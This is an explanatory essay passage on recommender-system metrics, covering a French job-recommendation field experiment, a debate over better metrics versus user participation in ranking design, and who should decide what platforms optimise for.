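Sometimes two proxies each capture part of what matters. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with France's public employment service, which could recommend jobs that match what people say they want or jobs they are likely to get.

| Job | Value if hired | Chance of being hired | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
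| Dream job | 100 | 1% | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Easy job to get | 5 | 30% | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Good job within reach | 40 | 10% | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The best recommendation is the third job, but ranking by preference puts the dream job first, and ranking by the chance of being hired puts the easy job first.

The two rankings disagreed just as much on real vacancies. The preference score compared each vacancy with the occupation, skills, location, pay and other conditions the person had given. The hiring score came from a model trained on past hires. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th by preference score, and the one with the best preference score ranked 4,403rd by hiring score.

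In March 2022, Bied and colleagues sent recommendations to job seekers in one French region, and 18,947 people took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by preference, by predicted hiring or by a mixture of the two. One mixture kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring scores, then ranked those by preference. It received the highest ratings, and people clicked on 15% more of its recommendations than of those chosen by preference alone.

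For a second experiment in June 2023, with 30,973 people, the researchers built a system that predicted hiring but also took account of people's preferences and their likelihood of applying. People applied for about twice as many of its recommendations as of those based on preference alone. Hires were too rare to show clearly which system was best, so Bied and colleagues used a model of job search to estimate how much each recommendation was worth. If a is the chance that the person applies and p is their chance of being hired if they do, the value of a recommendation is proportional to:

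p × −ln(1 − a)

People apply when they expect to gain, so a higher chance of applying suggests a larger gain. But the value of a recommendation also depends on the chance of getting the job. If someone has the same 0.4% chance of applying for two jobs, but a 1% chance of getting one and a 5% chance of getting the other, recommending the second is worth five times as much.

By this measure, the combined system did far better than the preference score and came close to the best possible ranking. A simpler system that predicted only applications was almost as good. Bied and colleagues therefore consider the loss from relying on behaviour modest here, but warn that it could be much larger where recommendations influence more strongly whether people apply.

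The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody asked the people who were hired whether they were happy in their jobs. It also ignores competition between applicants. If a system recommends the same vacancy to 100 people, it can be a good recommendation for each person considered separately, even though at least 99 of them won't get the job.

### Better metrics or more say for users?

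Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and helped write the workshop report, thinks platforms can reduce harm by adopting better metrics and revising them with users. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt cites his work when she warns that better metrics may make the Goodhart effect worse, because people will adapt to those too.

She therefore wants users to help design recommenders instead of only being modeled. Ekstrand and Willemsen made a similar case in a 2016 paper that calls for "better recommendations through listening to users". Hildebrandt connects this to democracy, where people who live with the consequences of a built environment should have a say in how it is built. She acknowledges that what counts as meaningful participation is still an open question.

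The two sides partly agree, since Hildebrandt accepts that some proxies are better than others and Stray wants to involve users. User participation doesn't remove the need for proxies. If a panel of users decides that their feeds should contain more useful posts, an engineer still has to define "useful" for the computer. A survey involves users only slightly if the platform chooses all the questions.

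The main disagreement is about how quickly a new metric deteriorates once people adapt to it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge can't settle this, because it changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, too few for creators to change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect creators to produce more constructive posts if a platform rewards such posts. Hildebrandt's argument suggests that creators would also learn to produce posts that the classifier rates as constructive but aren't.

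Facebook's two-year experiment is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Creators had plenty of time to adapt to the quality scores, but users whose feeds used all of them were still more active than the group whose feeds left some out. However, the experiment measured activity, so it doesn't show that people valued their feeds more. Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions" supports Hildebrandt, because the new points for comments also rewarded quarrels.

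A better test would introduce a new metric across a whole country or language community, so that creators have a reason to respond, and keep the old metric in similar places. The platform would also need to survey a random sample of users regularly and never use their answers for ranking. Suppose engagement correlates at 0.10 with those answers and the new metric starts at 0.20. If the new metric's correlation has fallen to 0.15 after a year, it is still an improvement on engagement, but if it has fallen to 0.05, Hildebrandt was right about that metric. To test participation as well, the platform could let users help revise the metric in some places and have its staff revise it alone in others.

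### Who should choose the target?

Even a perfect measure wouldn't settle whose interests a recommender should serve, or how much worse a user's feed may get for the benefit of others. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced hostility between the parties, which is probably good for society. But users reported worse experiences and spent about 7% less time on Facebook.

Different people could make different parts of this decision. Users have the best claim to decide matters that mainly affect them, such as whether they see more news or fewer celebrity videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the controls, so the default settings have to reflect what users want. Platforms could ask a random sample of users, including people who never open the settings, what the default should be.

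A person who enjoys posts that insult their neighbours can't be the only judge of whether a platform should promote those posts, because they harm other people. Elected lawmakers have a better claim than a company or a research team to set limits, but a government that could specify in detail what recommenders optimise for could also use that power to favour its own views. A safer law would require platforms to measure and reduce specific harms, as the DSA already does for systemic risks, and leave the rest of the ranking alone.

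Platforms have a legitimate interest in earning money, and may know better than anyone what is technically possible, but they shouldn't be able to present their own interest as the user's. They should publish the weight they give to advertising income or time spent, so that users can see how much of the ranking is meant to benefit them.

Someone has to make this choice even when there is no advertising to sell, as with the French job recommender. Bied and colleagues assumed that the employment service wanted to maximise the welfare of job seekers, and left employers out. That is a reasonable priority for a public employment service, but an employer that receives 100 applications for one vacancy might disagree with it.
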